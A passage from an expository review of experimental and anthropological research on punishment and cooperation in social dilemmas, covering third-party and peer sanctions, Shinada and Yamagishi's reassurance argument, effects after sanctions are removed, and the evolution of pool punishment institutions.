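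Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, assigned four third parties to each group in the four-player public goods game. The 280 participants were students in China, and each group played ten rounds. In every round, each third party received 32 tokens and could spend them to punish members, to reward them, or to do either, depending on the condition. Each token spent took three tokens from a member or gave a member three.

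Members contributed 12.4 of their 20 tokens on average with punishment, and 14.4 with both punishment and reward. Both averages were significantly higher than in groups without sanctions, where contributions declined. With rewards alone, members contributed 10.3 tokens, which was not significantly more than without sanctions. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could not establish that adding rewards to punishment helped.

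The result with punishment is close to the 13.9 tokens that students in Chengdu gave in Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's experiment, where members fined one another. But the third parties in Hou and colleagues' experiment were more like a well-funded official chosen by lot than a crowd of witnesses. All four paid for their decisions, but the experimenters carried out only one, chosen at random, without telling them. Each group therefore had one effective enforcer per round, with enough money to fine every member 24 tokens, twice the gain from free riding.

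### Small societies and large ones

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the dictator game with an observer in 15 populations in *Costly Punishment across Human Societies* (2006). In all of them, observers punished less often as the dictator's offer approached half. How much they would pay to punish varied widely, and economic and demographic differences did not explain the variation. Populations that punished more also behaved more altruistically. Frank Marlowe and colleagues (2008) found that people in larger, more complex societies punished significantly more as third parties than people in small societies.

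This does not fit well with the idea that bystanders kept order before there were states, since third-party punishment should then be common in the smallest societies. Perhaps it is not common because hardly anyone in a small community is uninvolved. The offender may be a neighbour or a cousin, and anyone who intervenes must live with the consequences. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, a man committed two murders before a community other than his own whipped him for the second. The game may also give misleading results. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner has objected that anonymity is very unusual for people in such societies.

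Helen Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) found that bystanders also favor their own group. In a dictator game with members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, observers punished much more heavily when the victim came from the observer's own group. Dictators gave less when the observer belonged to the dictator's group, apparently because they expected leniency.

### Guala's objection

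The philosopher Francesco Guala, in *Reciprocity* (2012), questioned whether such experiments explain cooperation outside the laboratory. He was challenging the theory of strong reciprocity, which holds that many people cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when doing so leaves them worse off. Guala accepted that experiments measure a real urge to punish, but denied they had shown that this urge sustains cooperation in ordinary life, where people have other options and offenders can retaliate.

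He distinguished the absolute cost of punishing, which is what the punisher gives up, from the relative cost, which is how much worse off the punisher ends up than those who don't punish. If a whole village shares the work equally, the relative cost is zero. A punisher who later benefits from a better reputation may have no net cost.

One of his examples comes from Colin Turnbull's account of the Mbuti, who hunt with nets in the Congo forest. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and caught an animal that would have run into theirs. The others mocked him and invited him to leave. The few families with him could not hunt alone, so he gave in, and the others emptied his huts of meat, though someone later brought him food. The punishment was material, but the others gave up little to impose it, because they acted together against a man who could not retaliate and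 they ate what they took.

Wiessner counted 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana, most of them purely verbal. Punishers suffered some bad consequence, such as a damaged relationship, in 8% of the episodes, and only 2% involved physical confrontation. Wiessner thought this gave cautious support to strong reciprocity, but Guala judged the punishers' material losses to be close to zero. The Hadza of Tanzania avoid even an argument. When the anthropologist Frank Marlowe asked what they did about a lazy or stingy person in camp, the most common answer was "we move away from them".

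A third-party experiment by Sebastian Lotz and colleagues (2011) supports Guala's point about options. Observers of a dictator game could punish the dictator, compensate the recipient, or do both. About 40% did both, 32% only compensated, and 6% only punished. Fehr and Fischbacher's observers could object to an unfair transfer only by punishing the dictator.

Guala found that larger communities made punishment less burdensome by organising it. Villages in the Trentino region of northern Italy kept written charters for their common pastures from the thirteenth century until Napoleon abolished the charters. The villages' guards kept a third of each fine, so enforcing the rules could pay, as it did in the villages Ostrom studied.

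### The replies and later evidence

Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson replied to Guala in the same issue of the journal, arguing that his standard was too strict. In their view, punishment raises the free-rider problem whenever punishers lose more by it than they personally gain, even if they lose little, and their theory does not require people to punish alone. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa without a central government, the community decides whether a warrior has been a coward. Men of his own age group then beat him, rather than the men who suffered from his cowardice.

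Their clearest example of serious harm to punishers comes from the Aranda of central Australia, whose elders decided when to execute a wrongdoer and sent young men to do it. In two recorded cases, the wrongdoer's relatives thought the execution unjust and killed the executioners. These young men died for enforcing the rules, but they were not bystanders who had volunteered to punish. Guala replied that such cases show coordination, and that the Turkana study had not measured what punishers lost.

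Simon Gächter and others replied that costly punishment should be hard to find, because a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. This is reasonable, since groups in his 50-round experiment with peer punishment needed few fines once they cooperated. Guala objected that both the presence and the absence of punishment would then support the theory. Wiessner's figures avoid this difficulty, because they cover occasions when people did punish, and even then punishers rarely lost much.

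Bowles and colleagues also cited evidence that behaviour in experiments predicts behaviour elsewhere. Brazilian shrimpers who contributed more in a public goods game cut larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape. This supports using such games to measure willingness to cooperate, but it does not show who would punish a shrimper whose traps had small holes.

A field experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues (2008) comes closer to the case of offences that hurt nobody in particular. They told American voters that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted, and turnout rose by about eight percentage points. The prospect of disapproval was enough, without the neighbours having to spend anything, although it took an organised mailing to create it.

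Raihani and Bshary reviewed the evidence seven years after Guala and reached a similar view: people outside the laboratory are often unwilling to punish when they have the chance, with the Turkana as a possible exception. People can instead refuse to help an offender, avoid them or compensate the victim. Raihani and Bshary added that third parties may benefit from a reputation for punishing if future partners hear of it, which is more likely in a close-knit population.

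### Appointing someone for the occasion

Communities without a state often appoint a punisher when they need one. Among the Walbiri of Australia, the local community judged the offence, chose the penalty and nominated the person to carry it out. It also named people to protect that person from revenge. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found reports of capital punishment in 24 of 50 foraging societies. In six of ten societies whose methods of social control he examined, the group assigned the killing to a close relative of the offender, because the family would not avenge a killing by one of its own members.

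Temporarily appointing one person to punish solves the volunteer's dilemma, because everyone knows whose job it is. It also prevents ten people from each imposing a full fine, and gives the punisher the group's backing against revenge. A group can get these advantages without Hobbes's permanent sovereign, but its members must be able to meet, agree on what happened and trust one another to stand by the decision. The Walbiri could do this more easily than strangers in a city. Where people cannot do it, the case for a standing enforcer is stronger, because bystanders' anger alone is an unreliable deterrent and gossip may not follow an offender who moves on.

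## Shinada and Yamagishi's argument for bringing back Leviathan, 2007 to 2008

Hobbes thought people needed an authority that could frighten all of them, so he would not have relied on bystanders or angry neighbours to keep order. In 2007 and 2008, Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi argued that researchers had overlooked how such an authority reassures people who would like to cooperate but fear being exploited. The threat of punishment has this effect as well as deterring would-be free riders.

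### The 2008 chapter

Shinada and Yamagishi's chapter *Bringing Back Leviathan into Social Dilemmas* appeared in 2008 in a volume of research on social dilemmas. They treated Hobbes as the ancestor of everyone who studies the subject and traced his remedy, coercion, through Olson's selective incentives and Hardin's mutual coercion. They noted that Hardin had even written that calling for voluntary compliance would be counterproductive. Economists had welcomed such advice, and over the previous ten years their experiments had revived social dilemma researchers' interest in coercion. Shinada and Yamagishi set out to review those experiments and add suggestions from social psychology.

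The review covers people's motives for punishing, the effect of group size, the choice between punishments and rewards, social sanctions, and whether sanctions leave a group better off once it has paid for them. It suggests future research on the harm sanctions can do, differences in how much people care about others' earnings, the treatment of outsiders, and the direct and indirect effects of punishment.

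"Leviathan" in the title therefore means coercion as a solution, whether or not a state or another central enforcer applies it. In much of the research under review, including the work on altruistic punishment, group members fined one another. Such experiments can show that a threat of punishment raises contributions, but not that a central enforcer does better than peers, that people would agree to create one and pay for it, or that it would use its power honestly. The next chapter in the same volume, by Yuval Samid and Ramzi Suleiman, came closer to Hobbes's subject by comparing several kinds of authority, from non-coercive to exploitative.

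### A guarantor of peace

Shinada and Yamagishi had set out their reading of Hobbes a year earlier, in the paper that reports their experiments. In their view, he was mainly concerned with people who prefer peace to war but dare not disarm while others might keep their weapons. Leviathan makes it safe for these people to disarm, so punishment is "a guarantor of Peace, not (strictly) its enforcer". Shinada and Yamagishi call it a popular misconception that Hobbes wanted a central authority to force unwilling people to disarm.

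This reading depends on the difference between the direct and indirect effects of punishment. The direct effect is a person's own fear of a fine, and the indirect effect is the expectation that others who face the same threat will cooperate. Olson's theory allows for only the direct effect, because its self-interested group members contribute only if they personally benefit. But most players in public goods games are conditional cooperators. Shinada and Yamagishi argue that these players must expect others to cooperate before they will do so themselves, though this expectation may not be enough.

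Like the assurance-game reading, this one fits people who want peace better than it fits people who enjoy conquest. Hobbes needed both the direct and the indirect effect. A sovereign too weak to restrain an aggressor would reassure nobody, so the indirect effect depends on the direct one, or at least on people's belief in it.

### A fine in a group of ten

A small direct effect can produce a large indirect one. Suppose each member of a group of ten either cooperates or does not, and a fine frightens two of them into cooperating. The other eight do not fear the fine, but each will cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. The first needs to expect at least two other cooperators, the second at least three, and so on up to the eighth, who needs all nine.

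Once the fine has brought in two cooperators, the member who needs two joins them. That makes three, which is enough for the member who needs three, and the chain continues until all ten cooperate. The fine's direct effect accounts for two cooperators and its indirect effect for the other eight, and without the fine none of the ten would have cooperated.

Now suppose the member who needed three others to cooperate needs four instead. The fine still gets two people to cooperate, and the member who needs two still joins them. But nobody else will join with only three cooperating, so cooperation stops there.

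| Situation | Members the fine deters | Members who cooperate in the end |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0 | 0 |
| Weak fine | 1 | 1 |
| Original fine | 2 | 10 |
| Original fine, but one member needs four others instead of three | 2 | 3 |
| Same changed group, with a fine that also deters one of the seven holdouts | 3 | 10 |

Two groups that differ by one step in one person's caution can therefore respond to the same fine in completely different ways. An enforcer who judged the fine only by how many people fear it would see no difference between them. If the enforcer understood the chain, they would try to bring in one more cooperator where it broke.

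A mistaken belief in the enforcer's strength can also restart the chain, even when its actual strength cannot. Suppose the fine deters only two people in the changed group, but everyone thinks it deters four. The member who needs two others to cooperate and the two who need four will then cooperate, making five with the two who fear the fine. If the group plays again and everyone can see this, the member who needs five joins, then the one who needs six, and so on until all ten cooperate.

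Shinada and Yamagishi make a similar argument about institutions, suggesting that the direct effect depends more on an institution's actual power, while the indirect effect depends more on people believing that others consider its punishments legitimate and effective. If enough people believe this, they comply, and their compliance confirms the belief. They connect this to Hardin's condition that those affected should agree to the coercion. Their experiments did not vary legitimacy, so this part of their argument remained conjecture.

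### Separating fear from reassurance

In most experiments on punishment, including Yamagishi's 1986 study, everyone in a group faces the same threat, so either the direct or the indirect effect could explain an increase in contributions. Repeated rounds make the two effects harder to separate. If fear of punishment leads one player to give more in one round, conditional cooperators may respond by giving more in the next, so the direct effect on one person becomes an indirect effect on the others. Shinada and Yamagishi therefore used a game that participants played only once.

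First-year students at Hokkaido University played in groups of three. Each received 800 yen and decided how much to give. Every yen a player gave brought one yen to each of the other two and nothing to the giver. If all three gave everything, each earned 1,600 yen, and if nobody gave anything, each kept 800. A free rider whose partners both gave everything would earn 2,400.

Shinada and Yamagishi compared three conditions in each of two experiments. Some participants faced no punishment. Others learned that they alone in their group might be punished. In the first experiment, the other two players did not know this, so these participants had reason to fear a fine but not to expect the others to contribute more. Any increase in their contributions therefore measured the direct effect. In the third condition, all three players faced punishment and knew it, and any further increase measured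 the indirect effect.

In the first experiment, which had 157 participants, the experimenter did the punishing, and players did not have to pay for it. A punished player lost half of the money they had kept. Players knew that the risk of punishment rose as they gave less, but not what the risk was. Because even a punished player was left with half of that money, a selfish player always did better by keeping something than by giving everything. A player who expected the risk to rise steeply might still have had a selfish reason to give part of the money.

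The second experiment, with 144 participants, used peer punishment. After seeing a player's contribution, one other player could spend up to 200 yen, and each yen spent took two yen from the target. The largest possible fine was therefore 400 yen, half of what a player gained by keeping everything. When only one participant faced punishment, the other two players now knew about it, since one of them could carry it out. The participant might therefore expect a little more from them, which would make the measured direct effect too large and the indirect effect too small. The instructions used the neutral word "reduce" instead of "punishment", in case the stronger word made people think of their duty to cooperate. The average amounts in yen were:

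| | No punishment | Only the participant faced punishment | All three players faced punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside punisher: contribution | 240 | 346 | 435 |
| Outside punisher: what participants thought the others gave | 274 | 329 | 401 |
| Peer punisher: contribution | 238 | 324 | 414 |
| Peer punisher: what participants thought the others gave | 236 | 286 | 371 |

With an outside punisher, the direct effect was 106 yen (p = 0.015) and the indirect effect was 90 yen (p = 0.038). With peer punishers, punishment raised contributions overall, but neither the direct effect of 86 yen (p = 0.10) nor the indirect effect of 91 yen (p = 0.09) was statistically significant on its own. The second experiment alone is therefore only weak evidence of an indirect effect. The two experiments together are more persuasive because their estimates of that effect are almost identical. Weighting each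 estimate by its precision gives an indirect effect of about 90 yen, with a standard error of 33.

Daniel Eek and colleagues had found this indirect effect in 2002 and called it a "spill-over effect". In their five-person groups, people cooperated more when another member faced a penalty, but only if that penalty was large enough to make cooperation the more profitable choice. Shinada and Yamagishi found the effect with penalties that would not have made a purely selfish player give everything. This matters for a weak enforcer, whose fines may be too small to satisfy the deterrence condition.

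#### Did the participants feel reassured?

If punishment works by reassurance, people should expect others to give more when those others also face it, and participants did. With an outside punisher, their estimates of what the others had given were 72 yen higher when all three players faced punishment than when only the participant did. With peer punishers, the difference was 84 yen, and both differences were significant.

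But participants gave these estimates after deciding how much to contribute, and they seem partly to have judged others by themselves. When an outside punisher could punish only them, they made higher estimates than participants who faced no punishment, even though the threat could not have affected the other players. Their own contributions were 106 yen higher and their estimates 55 yen higher. If estimates followed contributions at the same rate in the third condition, judging others by themselves would explain about 46 of the 72 yen, leaving about 26 for reassurance.

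Shinada and Yamagishi reply that this habit, if it affected decisions at all, could only have reduced the indirect effect they measured. It would have made participants who were the only ones facing punishment too optimistic and therefore too generous. This answers the objection that inflated expectations created the effect, but leaves open whether participants gave more because they expected more, or expected more because they had given more. Those who were the only ones facing punishment may also have given less because they resented being singled out. The gap between the second and third conditions would then reflect fairness as well as reassurance.

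The behavior of some other participants in the second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. To avoid deceiving anyone, Shinada and Yamagishi filled the groups in the second condition with two other players who faced no punishment. One of them could punish the participant, and both knew that the participant faced this threat. They expected the others to contribute an average of 326 and 314 yen, far more than the 236 yen expected by people in groups without punishment. But they gave 270 and 198 yen themselves, no more overall than the 238 yen that people gave without punishment.

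Shinada and Yamagishi offer two explanations. First, each of these players also had a partner who could free ride without risk, and conditional cooperators may hold back if even one member of the group can exploit them. In that case, an enforcer reassures them only if it can punish everyone. Second, reassurance may increase cooperation only when players also face a fine themselves. This would weaken Shinada and Yamagishi's reading of Hobbes, because his sovereign would then have to frighten peaceable people as well as protect them.

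### More cooperation for the same cost

The indirect effect also makes punishment better value. In the peer experiment, Shinada and Yamagishi calculated how much the group gained or lost for each participant who faced punishment, compared with a group without it. Every extra yen a player gave cost that player one yen and brought the others two, for a net gain of one. In yen, the gains and costs were:

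| | Only the participant faced punishment | All three players faced punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from higher contributions | 86 | 177 |
| Spent on punishing | 22 | 23 |
| Lost by those punished | 45 | 46 |
| Remaining gain | 19 | 108 |

Punishment cost about the same in both cases, but the group gained 108 yen per participant when everyone faced it and 19 yen when only one person did. Almost all the difference comes from the estimated indirect effect, which had a standard error of 53 yen, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. The advantage also depends on each yen given being worth two to the others. With a lower return, the same increase in contributions might not have paid for the fines.

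Shinada and Yamagishi present this as an addition to the argument that punishment is cheaper than the original public good. If the threat of punishment leads conditional cooperators to contribute, as well as the people who fear it, a group needs to pay for less punishment to reach a given level of cooperation. But the group's saving does not give any single member a reason to pay. Players in this experiment decided whether to punish after everyone had contributed, so those who paid gained nothing by it. The minority who did so spent an average of 88 yen. They punished 39% of players who had given less than they had, and 18% of players who had given more.

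The experiments are also far from a test of Leviathan. The outside punisher, like a central enforcer, had sole power to punish, but nobody had to pay for it and it had no interests of its own. The two experiments used different penalties and different participants, so the similar results do not mean that central and peer punishment work equally well. All the participants were students at one Japanese university, and each group had only three members. A chain of reassurance like the one in the group of ten cannot develop far among three people who play once. In a larger group that meets repeatedly, it could go much further or stop after a few steps.

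### Fines that backfire while in force

The argument for reassurance assumes that people remain willing to cooperate once punishment is introduced. Yamagishi had already questioned this in *Unintended Consequences of Some Solutions to Social Dilemmas* (Yamagishi 1989), where he warned that selective incentives may reduce people's "intrinsic motivation" to cooperate, meaning their willingness to do so without any reward or threat. If this motivation falls far enough, a fine could reduce the number of people who cooperate.

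The best-known example comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay after closing time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres. They counted late arrivals for four weeks, then six of the centres fined late parents for twelve weeks while the other four did not. More parents came late once they had to pay for it. According to the usual explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues summarise in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Hobbes similarly distinguished a punishment from the price of a crime.

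A fine larger than the extra time was worth to parents might still have brought them back on time. The way an authority introduces a fine also seems to matter. When a French city began fining parents who came late to its municipal day-care centres, late arrivals became less common. The city had included parents in the group that planned the fine, and it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the delay and the parents' income, and families who were persistently late could lose their place. So many differences make it impossible to say which one mattered, but the result is consistent with Shinada and Yamagishi's conjecture about legitimacy.

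Neither case tests the indirect effect well. A parent who comes on time does so mainly for the teacher's sake and loses little if other parents are late. Fining the others therefore gives that parent little reassurance to offset any damage to goodwill. Sanctions between two people also offer little reassurance about others. *Neural responses to sanction threats in two-party economic exchange* (2009) describes a trust game in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Players returned relatively less when threatened with a sanction, and they had less activity in brain areas involved in valuing social rewards. The threat changed a player's relationship with the investor, but there was no third person whose cooperation it could secure.

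In larger groups, a sanction can fail because it leaves people another way to defect. A factory that faces fines for dumping waste in a river might burn the waste instead. In *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) studied groups in which people had such an alternative. The sanction harmed the group's interests when people did not expect the other members to cooperate. This supports the emphasis on expectations. It also means an enforcer who punishes only some kinds of free riding may provide little reassurance.

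When the sanction covers the only way to free ride, contributions usually rise while it is in force. The Colombian villagers who played under a weakly enforced quota also collected less firewood, but only at first.

### When the sanction ends

Several psychologists have asked what happens to cooperation after a sanction ends. Contributions can fall even if the sanction did not destroy goodwill, as the group of ten illustrates. Suppose the fine has led all ten members to cooperate and the enforcer then abolishes it. The two who feared the fine stop at once, leaving eight cooperators. If members react to what the others did in the previous round, two more then stop each round, the most cautious first, until no one cooperates. Yet nobody has become less willing to cooperate, since each of the eight still requires as many other cooperators as before. To show that punishment did lasting damage,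 an experiment must find that cooperation falls below the level in similar groups that never had a sanction.

Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, developed a procedure for this comparison called "Removing The Sanction". In three experiments, people who had experienced a sanction trusted their fellow members less than did people who had not, and were less inclined to believe that others cooperated from inner motives. Psychologists explain this by how people judge each other's motives. If a colleague donates to charity when nobody is watching, others will probably think her generous, but if her employer fines people who don't donate, they can infer little about her character from the donation.

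The effect on behaviour was less consistent. The sanction undermined cooperation among people whose trust had initially been high. But Chen, Pillutla and Yao reported that cooperation after the sanction was otherwise no lower than in groups that had never had one. They suspected this was because participants never saw what the others had done.

#### Two experiments with different answers

Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, added the feedback they thought was missing. In their first experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in groups of four. Each student received 10 points a round, and the MPCR was 0.5. Some groups played five rounds with a sanction, either a 6-point fine for anyone who gave fewer than five points or a 6-point bonus for the highest contributor, and then five rounds without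 it. Average contributions in these groups fell from 5.6 to 3.9 points, while groups that had never had a sanction gave an average of 5.3 points in the later rounds.

This is the clearest evidence that a sanction can leave a group worse off than if the group had never had one, but it has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues combined groups that had fines with groups that had bonuses, so the result does not isolate the effect of punishment. Their statistical test also adjusted for each group's contributions in the first five rounds, which the sanctions had already influenced. Players could avoid the fine by giving only five points, half their endowment. Giving five points instead of none reduced a player's earnings by 2.5 points but avoided a loss of 6, so even a selfish player would give exactly five. Participants may have learned to regard that amount as enough.

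In their second experiment, 128 students in the United States imagined working from home on a translation project. For each working day, they divided ten hours between the group's project and their own work. In the second of three weeks, some groups faced a fine for the lowest contributor or a bonus for the highest, while others received an email from a supervisor stressing the importance of the group's work. The groups with a fine or bonus gave the project 4.5 hours a day in the first week, 6.0 in the second and 3.1 in the third.

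Chen and colleagues take the fall from 4.5 to 3.1 hours as evidence that sanctions undermine cooperation. But groups that received neither a sanction nor an email fell further, from 4.9 to 3.0. By the last week, the groups that had lost their sanction were giving about as much as those that had never had one. The groups that received the email gave 5.0 hours in the final week, which suggests the effect of an appeal may last longer than that of a fine. With only eight groups in each condition, however, the difference between these groups and those with no intervention was not significant at the 5% level.

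Members of the groups with sanctions also trusted one another less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was 3.0, compared with 3.3 in groups with no intervention and 3.7 in groups that received the email. The statistically significant difference was between the groups with sanctions and the other two combined, so part of the gap may come from the email raising trust rather than the sanctions lowering it.

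#### The 2023 null result

Mizuno and Shimizu (2023), in *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts*, tested punishment without rewards and preregistered their prediction. In an earlier experiment, they had found no lasting harm from punishment, but the participants had played five rounds without it before the fine began. Mizuno and Shimizu suspected that seeing others cooperate freely in those rounds had protected participants' trust, so they imposed the fine from the start in the new experiment, as in the Hong Kong experiment.

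The 200 participants, students at a Japanese university, played online in groups of four. Each received 20 points a round, with a marginal per capita return of 0.5. In half the conditions, anyone who gave fewer than 10 points was fined 12 points. After five rounds, the experimenters removed the fine and the groups played five more. Mizuno and Shimizu predicted that these groups would then give less than groups that had never had a fine. Instead, they gave more, 7.7 points compared with 5.7, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

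The three experiments can be compared as shares of the endowment that participants contributed:

| Experiment | With the sanction | After its removal | Groups that never had one, in the same later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong | 56% | 39% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, United States | 60% | 31% | 30% |
| Mizuno and Shimizu, Japan | 71% | 38% | 29% |

In every experiment, contributions dropped sharply when the sanction ended, but they fell below those of the comparison groups only in Hong Kong. Mizuno and Shimizu found that in Japan, the groups with a fine outcontributed the comparison groups by more each round while the fine was in force, but this lead shrank by almost three-quarters in the first round without it. This abrupt fall suggests that many participants had either contributed out of fear of the fine or stopped expecting others to contribute as soon as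 it was gone.

Mizuno and Shimizu considered whether contributions in their comparison groups were too low to reveal any harm. They thought contributions still had room to fall, but that lasting damage might be easier to detect in groups that cooperate more. They also suggested that two effects of a fine might have cancelled out. A fine may weaken trust but also teach people that free riding is wrong, so that some keep contributing afterwards. Their result cannot separate these effects, but it makes a large loss of cooperation unlikely in groups like theirs.

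While the fine was in force, participants in Japan gave 14.1 points on average, well above the 10 they needed to avoid it. A selfish player would have stopped at 10. Some people would have given more anyway, but the surplus is what one would expect if the fine also reassured conditional cooperators.

#### Trust in conduct and trust in motives

Shinada and Yamagishi found that people expected more cooperation from others who faced punishment, while Mulder and colleagues found that punishment made people trust others less. These findings are compatible because they mostly concern different beliefs. A driver may be confident that others will stop at a red light with a camera but doubt that they would stop without one. The indirect effect requires only confidence that others will cooperate while punishment is in place, though doubt about whether they would cooperate without it matters if enforcement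 fails.

The distinction does not fully explain the American experiment. Its trust questions were partly about conduct, such as whether other members would put in their share of hours, and groups with a sanction gave lower answers even though their members were contributing more. Perhaps people lose more confidence in others when they see a few of them free ride despite a fine than when there is no fine. If so, an enforcer who catches few offenders could fail to reassure anyone and also damage trust.

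Hobbes intended his sovereign to be permanent, so an experiment that abolishes a sanction after five rounds is not a direct objection to him. But real enforcers lose money, power or public support, and people who have come to rely on an enforcer may have little else to fall back on and find it hard to imagine doing without one. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found that people who already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly, whatever feedback they received, and that having it made them more pessimistic about whether the group could achieve its goals. They concluded that a sanctioning system can create the need for itself, and that introducing one may be irreversible. If they are right, strong support for an existing enforcer is poor evidence that a group could not have cooperated without it.

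## How groups create and pay for an authority, from 2010

People who already live under an enforcer tend to support it, but someone must first create it and pay for it. In Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, group members paid into a sanction fund, although a selfish member would have left the payment to others. From 2010, researchers looked for conditions under which even self-interested people would set up such a fund and keep it going. In their models and experiments, the most important condition was that the fund also punished people who did not pay into it, much as a state prosecutes tax evaders as well as thieves.

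### A model of copying and staying out

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, a paper that first appeared in *Nature* in 2010, modelled a population whose members neither plan ahead nor care about one another. Now and then a player looks at another player's earnings and switches to that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × *d*))

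where *d* is how much more the other player earns and *s* is the strength of imitation. If *s* is zero, a coin toss decides. If *s* is very large, players always copy someone who earns more and never copy someone who earns less. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, so one that has died out can return.

In the main example, players meet in groups of five. A contribution costs 1 unit and gives each of the other four members 0.75. Some players contribute but never punish, while free riders take part without contributing. Peer punishers contribute and then pay 0.7 units per free rider in the group to fine each one 0.7. Pool punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 units in advance into a fund, which fines every free rider 0.7 for each pool punisher in the group. The remaining players stay out and earn 1 unit whatever anyone else does. Players who join earn zero if everybody free rides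 and 1.3 if everybody contributes and pays into the pool, so joining is better than staying out only if enough others cooperate.

Punishers cannot take over a population of free riders if everyone has to play. The first to pay into a pool would earn −1.7 units while the free riders earned about zero, so nobody would copy them. Punishers can get started if players are allowed to stay out of the game. Among free riders, a player who stays out earns more than the rest, so others do the same until nobody plays. A lone contributor then finds no partner and earns 1 unit like everyone else, so chance decides whether a second player follows. If one does, the two earn 2 units each when they meet, and contributing spreads. Free riders then exploit the contributors, and the cycle starts again. Pool punishers, like contributors, can enter when nobody is playing, because two of them who meet earn 1.3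 units each, which is still more than the 1 unit from staying out.

Whether the pool lasts depends on whom it fines. Suppose four members of a group contribute and pay into the pool. The fifth member then earns:

| Fifth member's choice | If the pool fines only free riders | If the pool also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute and pay into the pool | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contribute without paying into the pool | 2.0 | −0.8 |
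| Free ride | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stay out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If only free riders face fines, a member gains 0.7 units by contributing without paying. Others copy this, the pool runs dry and free riders return. If non-payers face fines too, nobody can do better than to contribute and pay. With a population of 100, strong imitation and very rare experiments, the strategies prevail for the following shares of the time:

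| Punishment available | Contribute only | Free ride | Stay out | Pool punish | Peer punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool that fines only free riders | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | not available |
| Pool that also fines non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | not available |
| Peer punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% | not available | 94% |
| Both, with fines only for free riders | 2% | 2% | 1% | under 1% | 95% |
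| Both, with fines for non-payers too | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Peer punishment does equally well in the model whether or not punishers also fine those who fail to punish. When everyone contributes, a peer punisher has nobody to fine and looks the same as a contributor who would never fine anyone. Non-punishers can therefore multiply by chance until free riders can return. Payments into a pool come before the game, so everyone can see who has not paid. This makes pool punishment stable, but pool punishers pay 0.7 units in every round, even when nobody offends. They earn 1.3 units, while peer punishers with nobody to punish earn 2.

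The result depends heavily on the option to stay out. When Sigmund and colleagues made the game compulsory, free riders took over. The model therefore fits groups that people can leave, such as a fishing crew or an insurance club, but not the global climate, which nobody can opt out of. It also does not fit Hobbes's state of nature, where a person who keeps to himself still has to fear attack.

Later models narrowed the result further. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, found that a pool needs both the option to stay out and fines for non-payers unless payments into it act as a signal to other players. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, report that pools rarely emerge in very large populations even when people can stay out, but that a fund that rewards cooperation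 can start the process and later disappear. Sigmund and colleagues also left out antisocial punishment. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes that in models that allow it, players who stay out often punish contributors, which keeps cooperation from spreading.

### Paying for the police in the laboratory

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model with 20 groups of five students. In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join a public goods game and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them equally among those who had joined, so full cooperation earned each member €1.05. Members could pay €0.50 in advance for a "police", which then took €1 from every free rider for each member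 who had paid. Peer punishers paid after seeing the contributions, spending €0.50 to take €1 from each free rider.

Six groups could use only the police, six only peer punishment and eight both. Only free riders faced fines in the first ten rounds of the main game, but in the last 15 rounds contributors who had not paid for punishment could be fined too. In the groups with only the police, few members paid for the police at first, but most did once non-payers faced fines. In the groups with both kinds of punishment, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost vanished.

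Traulsen and colleagues interpret this as a preference for pool punishment, but members had little choice after the tenth round. If the other four paid, a member who refused saved €0.50 and lost €4. The only other way to avoid the fine was to stay out, which earned €0.40, less than the €0.55 each member earned when everyone contributed and paid. In the groups with only the police, the wider fines reduced average earnings by about a third. The earlier rounds are better evidence of what people preferred, because contributors could then refuse to pay without being fined. In those rounds, members of the eight groups with both options used the police only slightly more often than peer punishment.

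In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015), 238 students in Vienna played 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. In each round, a student chose to join a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment or a game with a punishment pool, or to stay out. A contribution cost 1 unit and gave the other players in the same game 3 units, split among them. Paying into the pool cost 0.5 units. In nine groups the pool fined only free riders, and in the other nine it also fined players who had not paid into it.

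| | Pool fined only free riders | Pool also fined non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the pool in the first round | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the pool in the last round | 19% | 63% |
| Chose peer punishment in the first round | 56% | 55% |
| Chose peer punishment in the last round | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the pool | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
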